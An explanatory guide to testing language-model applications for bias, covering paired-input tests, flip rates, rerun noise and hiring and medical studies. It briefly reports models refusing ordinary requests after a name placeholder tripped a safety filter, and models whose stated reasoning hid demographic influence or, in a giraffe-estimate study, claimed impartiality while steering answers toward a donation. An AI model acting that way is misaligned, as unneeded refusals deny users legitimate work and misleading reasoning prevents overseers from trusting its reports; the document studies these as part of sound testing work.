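# Testing custom AI applications for bias and for desired outcomes across varied user inputs

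## What is being tested, and what counts as bias

A large language model is a program that continues a given text, producing one likely piece after another until it has written an answer. Organisations usually build an application around the model rather than giving staff or customers the model alone. The application is the whole system users interact with: the model, its instructions, the documents it can draw on, filters and ordinary code. Companies use such applications to screen job applicants, summarise records, answer customers and advise employees.

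To test an application, someone gives it inputs and compares the outputs with the desired outcome, which is what the builder has decided the application should produce for each input, stated precisely enough to check. An input paired with a statement of an acceptable output is a test case. A test for bias also checks whether sex, race, age or another characteristic that ought not to matter affects what people get. A language-model application accepts whatever people type, in any wording or language, so testers see only a sample of what users might send, whereas they can list the fixed set of fields that a payroll program accepts.

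A screening assistant will serve as the running example. It reads a CV and a job description and answers whether to interview the applicant.

### One CV on its way through the application

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the usual parts of an application: an input filter, a system prompt, an external store of documents, the model and an output filter. Each part can change what happens to an applicant.

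The CV goes through the input filter first. The filter might delete the name, the date of birth and the word "female", but it will probably miss some cues, which are the details that signal a person's group. IMDA gives the example of completed National Service, which implies that a candidate is Singaporean and male. A filter can also block an input entirely, and this can have a large effect. Anthropic put automatic classifiers in front of its model Claude Fable 5 to catch questions about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI scored the model at 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when a second model answered the blocked ones, and at 55.56% when the blocked questions counted as failures. A microbiologist's CV could plausibly trigger a similar filter.

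The system prompt comes next. It contains the standing instructions that the builder gives the model before any user input arrives, such as an instruction to judge applicants only against the job description. *Position is Power* (2025) tested whether the placement of information affects bias. It gave six commercial models the same demographic information, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, and compared how the models then described different groups. Placing the information in the system prompt produced more bias in almost every comparison, and the gap tended to grow with model size. A builder who puts an applicant's age and sex in the system prompt may therefore get different behaviour from one who leaves them in the CV.

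System prompts can also introduce bias when the user's input is neutral. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) traced part of the demographic bias in image generators to default system prompts, which led the language model to add gendered wording to plain requests for a picture of someone in a given occupation. Removing the prompts reduced the share of gendered words. System prompts can also help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests.

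The assistant may then look up information, such as the company's grading criteria or notes on earlier hires. In this process, called retrieval-augmented generation, a search component (the retriever) picks passages that seem relevant and adds them to what the model reads. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes experiments that changed only a demographic cue in the input. The retriever returned different content in 28.52% of cases, with racial cues causing the most changes and age cues the fewest. The experiments used small language models, but retrieval happens before the model writes anything, so a larger model alone would not fix that step.

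The documents' content matters just as much. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025), every model showed more gender bias when it drew on a stereotyped collection and less when it drew on a counter-stereotyped one. In *The Other Side of the Coin*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that adding retrieval often increased unfairness in models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size. This finding is relevant to companies that run small models on their own machines.

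The model then reads the assembled text and writes an answer. An output filter checks the answer for harmful or private content, and ordinary code converts it into "interview" or "do not interview". This conversion can also introduce errors, for instance if the code searches for the word "recommend" and the model has written "I would not recommend".

### What a published score leaves open

Developers publish bias scores for their models. One common benchmark is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a set of short questions about people from different social groups, some of which don't give enough information to answer. Anthropic still includes it in its system card of September 2026. Developers also need to specify what each score measured. In the same card, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights (the numbers that make up a model) but different safeguards, so each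 evaluation has to state which configuration it used.

A good score on short artificial questions may not predict behaviour in real tasks. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three standard tests of gender and occupation, such as which of two workers a pronoun refers to, with three realistic writing tasks: bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users and exercises for people learning English. It applied the same three measures of bias to both kinds of task. Among the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the middle one looked least biased on all the standard tests but in only two of the nine realistic comparisons. Choosing a size at random would be right in about three. Results also differed among the realistic tasks, which is perhaps more awkward, because a good score on bedtime stories does not carry over to language exercises either.

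The models are old now and the study covered one kind of bias, so its figures are only of historical interest. But different measures of bias still give conflicting results. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) ranked a set of models with several widely used methods and got different rankings (*Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*).

Bouchard (2024) concludes in *Bring Your Own Prompts* that testers should assess a use case, defined as a model paired with a population of prompts (the texts the model receives) from which they can draw a representative sample. By this definition, a model that screens both nurses in Leeds and software engineers in Manila has two use cases, and finding no bias in how it screens the nurses does not show that it screens the engineers without bias. The paper comes with LangFair, a free software library that takes a sample of an organisation's own prompts, generates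 responses and computes measures of bias.

The revised version of the paper tests the idea on five models from OpenAI and Google and five sets of prompts, with about 25,000 responses for each combination. Every model produced toxic text roughly 20 to 150 times as often on prompts chosen to provoke it as on harmless ones. The choice of prompts could also reverse a comparison between models. On prompts that invite agreement with a gender stereotype, a classifier marked 23.0% of GPT-4o-mini's responses as stereotyped, compared with 11.8% for the larger GPT-4o. On open-ended prompts about what a man or a woman should do, the rates were 2.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.7% for GPT-4o.

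On the provoking prompts, the share of toxic responses ran from 18.1% for the best model to 64.5% for the worst, a wider spread than four of the five models showed across all their prompt sets. Bouchard's claim that differences between prompt sets within one model consistently exceed differences between models on one prompt set is therefore a little too strong. The choice of model matters, but choosing well requires knowing the prompts.

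For an application, the "model" in the pair is the whole chain described in the previous section, from input filter to output filter. The population of prompts is harder to define. A company can sample the CVs it received last year, but not what the public will type into a chatbot that opens next month. Bouchard accepts that the method does not fit such cases and recommends that operators monitor the responses as they come instead.

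### The same CV, two answers

An application can give different outputs for the same input. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, or piece of text, and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at a temperature of zero, the model should in theory always choose the most likely token and so give the same output every time.

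Setting a model's temperature to zero may not make its answers repeatable. A provider processes many customers' requests together in batches, and the make-up of a batch can slightly alter the arithmetic. That can be enough to change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and with it the rest of the answer. Providers may also release a new version of a model under an old name. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy on the same set of questions changed by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. Some models do not offer the setting. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 is one of them, and describes three identical runs of a programming task with that model. The overall success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid results changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements.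 In hiring, a steady average can likewise hide changes in the results for individual applicants.

Borderline applicants are the most likely to get different answers from the same CV. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across different processors and batch sizes. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 changed significantly. Random sampling adds further variation. If the assistant answers "interview" for a CV with probability *p*, two independent runs on the same CV disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is about 2% at *p* = 0.99, 18% at *p* = 0.9 and 50% at *p* = 0.5.

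A tester who changes the name on a CV and gets a different answer has learned little until they know how often the answer changes when the CV stays the same. IMDA advises builders to fix a recommendation that keeps changing between runs before they draw any conclusion about bias. Not all variation needs fixing, though. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that variation matters when separate runs differ in something the surrounding process depends on. Two differently worded explanations for the same interview decision may be harmless.

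### Three meanings of bias

Calling a screening tool biased can mean that it treats two otherwise identical applicants differently. A paired-input test checks for this by changing one detail that should not matter, such as the name, and comparing the two outputs. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the decision changes.

They can also mean that the tool produces different results for different groups of real applicants. A parity test checks for this by comparing rates over a whole set of cases. It may compare selection rates, the share of each group that receives the favourable decision, or error rates, such as how often the tool rejects qualified people from each group. To measure error rates, someone must have established who was qualified.

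An application can pass either of these tests and fail the other. Suppose that the assistant ignores names but rejects everyone with a year's gap in employment, and that 30% of the women and 10% of the men who apply have such a gap. If it selects half of the remaining women and half of the remaining men, it selects 35% of all the women and 45% of all the men. Swapping names on CVs changes none of its decisions, but the women's selection rate is 78% of the men's. That is just under the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for spotting possible adverse impact on a group.

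Suppose instead that a woman's name loses applicants some interviews for warehouse jobs and gains them just as many for reception jobs. The overall selection rates match, so a parity test that pools all the jobs detects no difference, but a paired-input test detects decisions that flip in both directions.

The fairness of the employment-gap rule depends on whether the gap is relevant to the job, which no test can determine. IMDA asks builders to start by listing which characteristics may legitimately influence the decision and which may not. It also warns that comparing outputs with known correct answers assumes those answers are right. If the "qualified" labels come from a manager who undervalued women, the assistant can match them perfectly and be as unfair as the manager.

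Practitioners sometimes mix the two methods, and the results then need careful interpretation. One case study in IMDA's Starter Kit concerns Mind Interview, a Taiwanese firm whose tool scores candidates' answers to interview questions. The testing company Asenion invented candidates of different sexes and races, gave them all the same answers, and applied the four-fifths rule to the scores. That rule is a parity measure, but because the answers were identical, a gap could only have come from the tool's response to the demographic details. The exercise could not test whether real applicants from different groups tend to answer in ways that the tool scores differently.

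A third form of bias is slanted or stereotyped wording, which comparing yes-or-no decisions does not reveal. The assistant may recommend the same applicant under a man's name and a woman's name, but describe the man as a natural leader and the woman as a caring presence in the team. The hiring manager reads these descriptions along with the recommendation. IMDA gives a similar example and notes that a fixed rule can compare "accept" with "reject", but judging a change in reasoning may require a human reader or another language model.

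Software can also compare the texts directly. Bouchard compared responses to pairs of open-ended prompts that differed only in a gendered word, and found average similarity scores between 0.51 and 0.57, where 1 means identical in meaning. For summaries of conversations, the scores were around 0.9. The low scores are hard to interpret by themselves because two responses to the same open-ended prompt also differ. Bouchard also points out that some differences are appropriate, since good medical advice may vary with the patient's sex.

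### How the Starter Kit organises the work

IMDA recommends three steps: identify the risks that apply and set thresholds, run the tests, then assess the results. Its advice draws on a pilot in which more than 30 companies took part in real tests. Bias in decisions is one of the five risks the advice covers, along with inaccuracy, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to malicious prompts.

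IMDA wants organisations to set a threshold, or pass mark, before testing so that nobody moves it after a disappointing result, though they may revise it later if they can justify the change. No single threshold suits every application. If a law or the severity of the harm dictates a limit, that limit applies. Otherwise, a builder can compare the application with the people who did the job before, its own previous version or similar products. For the screening assistant, the comparison with people seems the natural one, and the company would need to find out how consistent its recruiters were.

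There are two kinds of test. Output testing looks only at what goes into the application and what comes out, here the CV and the decision. It comes closest to what applicants will experience, but it does not locate the cause of a fault. Component testing examines the application's parts. Testers can try one part in isolation, for example by running a hundred CVs through the input filter and counting the gender cues that remain. They can also run the whole application with and without a part, such as the retrieved documents, and compare the results. IMDA recommends some component testing even when the outputs look fine, since an application can reach a correct answer after retrieving the wrong documents. For bias, IMDA lists the model, the system prompt and the input filters as the parts to examine. The experiments on retrieval are a good reason to add the document store.

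IMDA's Starter Kit recommends ready-made benchmarks for several of the other risks, but lists "Not Applicable" for bias in decisions. It mentions the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering only as a resource for finding stereotyped content. Each use has its own definition of fairness, list of characteristics that should count and correct answers, so a company that wants to know whether its screening assistant is fair has to build the test itself.

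Several kinds of evidence can go into that test. Paired inputs show whether a detail that should not matter changes the output. Cases with known answers show whether the application makes more mistakes about one group than another, and graded answers show whether free-form text is what the builder wanted. Varied inputs show whether good behaviour holds across new wordings, formats and situations. Statistical theory limits what any number of passed tests can establish, especially about rare failures. Trials and live records show what happens once real people use the system. Where the law requires audits, an organisation must also establish what it has to demonstrate to outsiders and how long those findings remain true.

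## Changing one personal detail and comparing the outputs

In a field experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with fictitious CVs, putting white-sounding names on some and Black-sounding names on others. Employers called back more of the applicants with white-sounding names. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) cites a review of more than 140 such studies in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time. It also cites an experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

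If an application handles each request separately, a tester can give it the same CV under two names, as often as the budget allows, because it has no record of the first CV when it reads the second. A field experimenter can't easily do this with one employer, who would notice, so field experiments usually compare averages over many employers.

### Building the pairs

The tester starts with base cases, such as CVs that the company received last year. The tester doesn't need to know which applicants were qualified, and IMDA considers the method suitable when that information is missing. But the base cases must leave the application something to decide. If every CV comes from an obviously unqualified applicant, the assistant will reject them all under any name and the flip rate will be zero. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes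 a similar problem. Its pilot cases included the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10, and two of the four models repeated that number every time. A copied number can't reveal bias, so Young and Matthews removed the rating from the main experiments.

Testers also have to exclude cases where the changed detail legitimately matters. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, swapped the gender in social care records after removing any that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts. A record about a mastectomy, for example, would not describe a comparable situation if the patient were changed to a man.

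Next, the tester chooses the detail to change. They can change gender directly, by replacing "female" with "male", or indirectly, through cues such as a pregnancy, caring responsibilities or gendered wording. They can also add a detail that the base CV lacks, to see what would happen if the input filter missed it.

IMDA also recommends testing combinations of details. If the assistant marked down mothers but treated fathers like everyone else, changing the gender on CVs that don't mention children wouldn't reveal this bias. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Two genders and six ethnic groups already require twelve versions of every CV.

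The versions should differ only in the chosen detail, and this needs checking. Keita and colleagues ran an automatic comparison that rejected any difference outside the cues they had inserted. Rickman discarded pairs whose sentence counts or words per sentence did not match.

Names need particular care because a single name can affect the output separately from the group it represents. Young and Matthews used two names for each group, and one model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of white men. Almost all of the difference came from one of the two white men's names. On a ten-point scale, the other patients scored an average of 0.133 points higher than "Greg Baker" but only 0.010 points higher than "Todd Walsh". If the test had used only Greg Baker, the result would have looked like a small bias against white men.

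The tester then runs every version several times with the same settings, preferably over the same period. If all the men's CVs run in March and all the women's in April, the effect of a model update could look like a gender gap. Keita and colleagues had to generate some versions in later runs, so they marked those results and checked whether their conclusions held without them.

Finally, the tester compares the outputs within each pair. For yes-or-no decisions, this gives a flip rate, the share of pairs in which the decision changed. For scores or rankings, IMDA suggests recording how far the result moved and whether it crossed a decision threshold. For example, a change from 71 to 70 turns a pass into a fail if the pass mark is 71.

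### A worked example

Suppose the tester makes two versions of each of 1,000 CVs, A with a man's name and B with a woman's name, and runs each version once. The assistant accepts both versions of 300 CVs and rejects both versions of 640. It accepts only version A of 40 CVs and only version B of 20.

The decision flipped in 60 of the 1,000 pairs, so the flip rate is 6%. The assistant accepted 340 men and 320 women, a net gap of 2 percentage points. The net gap measures how far the flips favoured one group. If 30 flips had favoured men and 30 had favoured women, the flip rate would still be 6% but the net gap would be zero.

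McNemar's test is the standard way to check whether a split such as 40 to 20 could easily arise by chance. It ignores the 940 pairs in which both versions got the same decision, since they carry no information about direction. If the name has no effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way, so the 60 flips should behave like 60 coin tosses. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

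(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 400 / 60 = 6.67

A value at least this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01), so the tester has fairly good evidence that the man's name helps.

A low statistic is harder to interpret because an even split could mean that the name has no effect, or that it helps men in some jobs and women in others. The tester can check for the second pattern by running the test separately for each job, ideally using groupings chosen beforehand.

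### Rerunning the same input

Some of the 60 flips would probably have happened even if the name had stayed the same, so the tester needs to measure how often the result changes when the same CV is run again.

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a clinical agent's decisions changed when its input stayed the same. The agent, a model that works through a patient's case in stages and makes a decision at each, ran ten times on each of 16 invented cases, and the researchers recorded six yes-or-no decisions per run. Across all cases and decisions, two runs of the same case disagreed 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug. Across six models, four of which had 8 billion parameters or fewer, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, with no clear relation to size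 or vendor. The figures are rough because there were only 16 cases, and the researchers' first attempt, with four cases, had given 13.6% for the main model.

This rate is called the instability floor. In the worked example, suppose that rerunning identical CVs flips 5% of decisions. Most of the 6% flip rate is then noise, but that does not mean the name accounts for only the remaining percentage point and hardly matters.

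Let *a* be the probability that the assistant accepts version A of a CV, and *b* the probability that it accepts version B. The two decisions differ if it accepts A and rejects B or the reverse, so the probability of a flip is *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*). As before, two runs of A disagree with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*), and two runs of B with probability 2*b*(1 − *b*). Bellibatlu and colleagues show that these quantities fit together simply:

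probability of a flip = average of the two rerun rates + (*a* − *b*)²

Because the effect of the name is squared, it almost disappears from the flip rate. A name that changes the chance of acceptance by 10 percentage points adds only 1 point to the flip rate. In the worked example, the extra 1% could come from a 50-point change in the chances of 4% of the applicants. That would also produce the 2-point net gap, and it would be serious for the applicants concerned. (With 1,000 pairs, the 1% is itself too uncertain to rely on.)

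The formula also shows why the tester should rerun both versions. Suppose the assistant accepts version A of a borderline CV 50% of the time and version B 90% of the time. Two runs of A will disagree 50% of the time, and so will a run of A and a run of B. A tester who reran only A would find the two disagreement rates equal and miss the 40-point difference in acceptance.

McNemar's test is less affected by the noise. Random flips should be equally common in both directions, so they make a real gap harder to detect but don't create one. The 40-to-20 split is therefore still evidence of a gap even if most of the flips are random. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that one run of each version is enough for this purpose if there are many independent cases. Finding out whether the name affected a particular applicant's result requires repeated runs of both versions of that applicant's CV.

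Testers can reduce the noise, but doing so can change what they are testing. Taking the majority decision from five runs removed 39% of the disagreement in the main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but a company that deploys a single run will not get the same stability. Setting the temperature to zero removed all disagreement in three of four models on the researchers' own computer. A model they reached through a commercial provider still gave conflicting decisions in 2.3% of comparisons.

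High disagreement can also be a sign of a badly specified question. The agent had no criteria for the decision about controlled drugs, so it may have interpreted the question differently each time. A screening assistant told to pick "strong" candidates could have the same problem.

Some models accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, and using the same seed for both versions can reduce random variation between their outputs. If the rerun rate was measured with new seeds, it should be compared with results where both the personal detail and the seed changed. In Young and Matthews's first experiment, the model Ministral 3 changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.1% of reruns with a new seed. Changing the patient's stated race or sex as well as the seed changed 18.8% of decisions, slightly above the rerun rate. Changing race or sex while keeping the same seed changed only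 7.6%, which can look reassuringly low beside the rerun rate.

### Gender in 617 care records

Rickman's study applied the method to free text instead of decisions. Social workers in a London local authority had written short descriptions of older people's care needs. Local authorities may want a language model to summarise such notes. After removing unsuitable records, Rickman had 617, with 361 originally about women and 256 about men. Llama 3 corrected the spelling of each record and then swapped the gender to make a second version. Four models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

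The models are all old. Google's Gemma (7 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion) came out in 2024, and the comparison models, BART and T5, date from 2019. The results are weak evidence of how a current model would behave, but the contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 is still instructive.

Gemma used about 5% more terms for physical health in the men's summaries than in the women's, and about 8% more for mental health. It used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair, the man's summary mentioned that he had gone into hospital after a fall and received treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned the fall and "subsequent health complications". Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in any word, theme or measure of tone.

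Rickman also checked whether Gemma was inventing illnesses for men or leaving them out for women. Rickman searched the summaries from all four models for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented mentions out of about 1.6 million opportunities, so omission was the main explanation. Rickman had planned to use three programs that score the tone of a text, but dropped one because it gave different scores to the male and female versions of the original records. Its scores would have shown bias even in an even-handed summary.

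The study has no strict rerun baseline. In an earlier working paper, Rickman acknowledges that random variation alone will produce some differences in wording, and relies on the six lengths and the agreement between several measures. About 400 invented care notes gave a similar pattern. Random variation seems unlikely to explain Gemma's results, since Llama 3 also ran at its default settings and showed nothing comparable.

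The working paper also raises a problem with significance tests. BART described women as making "unwise" decisions 12 times and men 5 times, which is not a significant difference. But a social worker reads one summary at a time, and a single unfounded remark like this could affect someone's care. Rickman did not test whether the differences in wording change the care people get.

### Changing several details at once

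In real CVs, the name is rarely the only clue to a person's sex or ethnicity. Keita and colleagues therefore used several cues together to make twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. In one example, two versions have the same work history, education and skills, but Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her) is an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him) is a "technical" professional and "technical lead".

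Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human-resources expert. When instructed to consider the whole profile, the models gave the male versions a higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role. The gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The models are again dated. GPT-3.5 has been retired and GPT-4o-mini is from 2024. The Llama and Mistral models are small, and the DeepSeek model is large.

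The design has an obvious difficulty. "Technical lead" and "people manager" suggest different jobs, and a model could reasonably attach different salaries to them. To separate the causes, the researchers took 300 of the CVs and also made mixed versions, giving the man's name, title and pronouns to the female-coded description and the reverse. GPT-3.5 was no longer available, so four models took part. These are the results for the ordinary recruiter, as a percentage of the average salary for the original female versions:

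| Model | Effect of male name, title and pronouns | Effect of male-coded description | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

The description raised the estimate in all four models. The name, title and pronouns had a clear effect in three of them, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. In the senior role, they had a clear effect only in Llama. The headline gap of 0.98% to 2.82% is therefore partly a response to gender and partly to wording the researchers chose. A builder can test a realistic bundle of cues, but needs the mixed versions to find out which cues caused the result.

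Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, changed only the name. They converted 60 CVs into the standard Japanese format and gave each one twelve men's and twelve women's first names, always with the surname Sato. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored the applicants from 1 to 10. Applicants with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average, the opposite direction from Keita and colleagues' result. The direction can depend on the choice of cue, the context and the form of the question. The researchers ran each condition only once, at temperature zero, so they could not measure how much individual scores varied between runs.

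They then tried two fixes and repeated the test with each. Telling the models to disregard gender made no meaningful difference. Automatically replacing the name with a placeholder removed nearly all of the effect, which confirmed that the name was responsible. But the placeholder also caused GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests, apparently by triggering the model's own safety filter. A company that tested only the name filter would have missed this, so it makes sense to repeat a paired-input test on the whole application after every fix.

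### Pain treatment and the meaning of "no difference"

Doctors in the United States have tended to give patients from ethnic minorities less treatment for pain than white patients. Young and Matthews tested whether language models would do the same. Their November 2026 audit covers 17 models, including models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families. They ran some models in more than one configuration, for example with extended reasoning on and off, for a total of 24 configurations.

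The models assessed six cases written by the researchers, and most also assessed 50 from Q-Pain, a public set of cases written by clinicians. Each patient appeared as a man and a woman of each of four races, with race and gender indicated by either an explicit label or a name. The researchers compared the outputs for each of the other patients with those for a white man who had the same condition.

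The researchers made 1,386 comparisons. Some differences would look significant by chance among so many, so they corrected for the number of tests, and no difference remained significant. Six differences were significant under a less strict correction within a single configuration. In all six, a Black patient got a higher pain rating or more opioid treatment than the white man.

A test that finds no difference is weak evidence of equal treatment if it was too small to detect one. The researchers therefore also checked whether they could rule out differences above a certain size. For pain ratings on the Q-Pain cases, they could rule out a difference of more than a quarter of a point, on a scale from 0 to 10, in 237 of 238 comparisons. The results for opioid decisions were less certain. The first experiment, with four models and six cases, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage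 points. On the Q-Pain cases, 9 of the 17 configurations offered opioids to the white man at least 95% of the time, which left little room for anyone else to be offered them more often.

Results varied far more between models than between patients. The white man got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, gave identical pain ratings to all patients with the same condition in the researchers' own cases. On Q-Pain, it matched the expert's recommended treatment only 5% of the time, and when it differed, it had usually chosen the higher dose. The expert's answer is not the only defensible one, but a model can clearly treat all patients the same and still not give the answers its builder would want.

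GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Llama models all date from 2024 or 2025, though the panel includes some newer models, such as Beam, an open model released in October 2026. The researchers also tested the models on their own, with no system prompt and only one form of prompt. A hospital could not rely on the result to clear its own application, especially since even the reasoning setting changed how often some models offered opioids.

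### Invented applicants and real ones

The Mind Interview test described earlier shows how a company might apply the method to a product already in use. Its invented candidates differed in sex and race but all gave the same answers. The test was part of a pilot that IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched in February 2025. The pilot paired specialist testing firms with organisations that had deployed applications, according to the Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*.

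The AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025) describes more of the test procedure. The tool being tested scores candidates' answers to an employer's top three interview questions, and only hiring managers see the scores. Because the scores varied between runs, the testers (Asenion, then called Fairly AI) repeated the scoring and calculated how many runs they needed. They also checked that good answers scored above the average and bad ones below it. This check is useful because a tool that gives everyone the same score would pass any test for bias.

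The published account gives the method but not the resulting scores, so outsiders can't judge how well the tool did. Using the four-fifths rule as the pass mark is also open to question. In the worked example above, the women's selection rate was 94% of the men's, which would pass easily, although McNemar's test gave good evidence of a gap. When the candidates' answers are identical, it is more suitable to compare the gap with the variation between reruns than with an 80% threshold.

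If the scores differ by more than they vary between reruns of the same input, the stated sex or race must be the cause, since nothing else differs. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that swapping a description tests the response to that description, not what would have happened if the person had really belonged to another group. A name may also suggest education, income or citizenship, so even a clear effect of names is not purely an effect of race.

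Fixed answers also remove real differences between applicants, such as which jobs they apply for, how confidently they describe an achievement and whether they make small mistakes in a second language. A tool that penalises modest phrasing or imperfect grammar could score some groups lower in practice and still pass the Mind Interview test.

More detailed invented applicants only partly solve this. The auditing firm FairNow's synthetic applicants may lack the variety of real ones and may lag behind changes in who applies, according to a case study in the OECD's catalogue. A tester can vary only the phrasing or grammar between versions, but must first notice that applicants differ in that way.

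## Why paired-input tests reach different verdicts

The tests described so far produced different results. Keita and colleagues found higher salary estimates for men, Hoffstedde and colleagues found higher scores for women, and Young and Matthews found no significant difference by race or sex. The studies used different models, but that can't fully explain the differences, because audits of the same model have also produced conflicting results. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists earlier audits of GPT-3.5 that found discrimination in both directions. In one audit, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B favored women's names when choosing from a set of job candidates, but gave women lower salaries when evaluating candidates one at a time.

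A tester who changes one personal detail and compares the outputs still has to decide what else the prompt contains, how to signal the person's group, what kind of answer to ask for and how to word the question. Any of these decisions can change the result.

### Adding company details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first tested models in a simple setting. They took about 110 real CVs from the IT sector, changed the names to signal race and gender, and told the model to screen each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, from a short legal reminder to a detailed set of fairness principles. The interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by less than 2 percentage points in all four open models.

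The researchers then kept the instructions against bias in the prompt and added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, all four models favoured Black applicants. The gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Across all the settings, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female applicants.

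Meta's description of its culture mentions people "from all backgrounds", which could have encouraged the models to favour some groups. Karvonen and Marks removed all such phrases and still found gaps of similar size.

The details also interacted in ways a builder would struggle to predict. The gap with Meta's details disappeared when the commercial models wrote a short explanation before deciding, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. One possible reason is that a strict rule changes which applicants are borderline, and a name can tip the decision only for borderline applicants.

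In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the name changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same set of CVs, paired with job descriptions. It found gaps of about 3 to 5 points, again in favour of women and people with Black-sounding names, where the models rarely cited gender or race as a reason. In many other combinations of model and cue, the reasoning did cite race or gender, although the researchers also counted statements that it was "not a factor". Reading the reasoning may therefore reveal some bias, but it can't replace comparing the decisions.

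The problem also occurs outside hiring. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned that an answer on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause. Claude models often adjusted their estimates until they reached the side that would trigger the donation, while repeatedly stating that they were being impartial.

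The models Karvonen and Marks tested are now old, and most of their prompts had no detailed job description. But they compared simple and realistic prompts within the same models, using the same CVs and names, so the added context must have caused the change in results. A builder who tests a bare model and then adds a company description has not tested the finished application.

### Names, dialects and labels

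The choice of demographic cue can matter more than the group it represents. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 14.8 million prompts, in which imaginary users asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether someone had treated them illegally. The correct answer never depended on race or gender.

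The researchers signalled the user's group by telling the model the user's first name, stating the group explicitly, including an earlier conversation with a real person from that group, or rewriting the question in African American English. For each question, they measured how far the cue moved the average answer from the answer given without it.

If two cues raise and lower the answers to the same questions in the same pattern, their shifts have a correlation of 1. When the same kind of cue indicated race, the shifts for Black and white users had a correlation of about 0.98. When different kinds of cue indicated the same group, the correlation was only about 0.66. Much of the effect of adding a name therefore occurred whichever race the name suggested.

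A correlation of 0.98 does not rule out bias. If a model recommended $1,000 less to every Black user, the two sets of shifts would still correlate perfectly. Tonneau and colleagues also compared average outcomes for each of the nine combinations of model and task. In eight of them, one cue showed a clear advantage for Black users and another a clear advantage for white users. Gender cues conflicted in the same way, also in eight of the nine. In 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender, a test with a single cue disagreed with the direction that most cues gave. The majority isn't necessarily right, but a tester who uses only one cue would not know that the others disagree.

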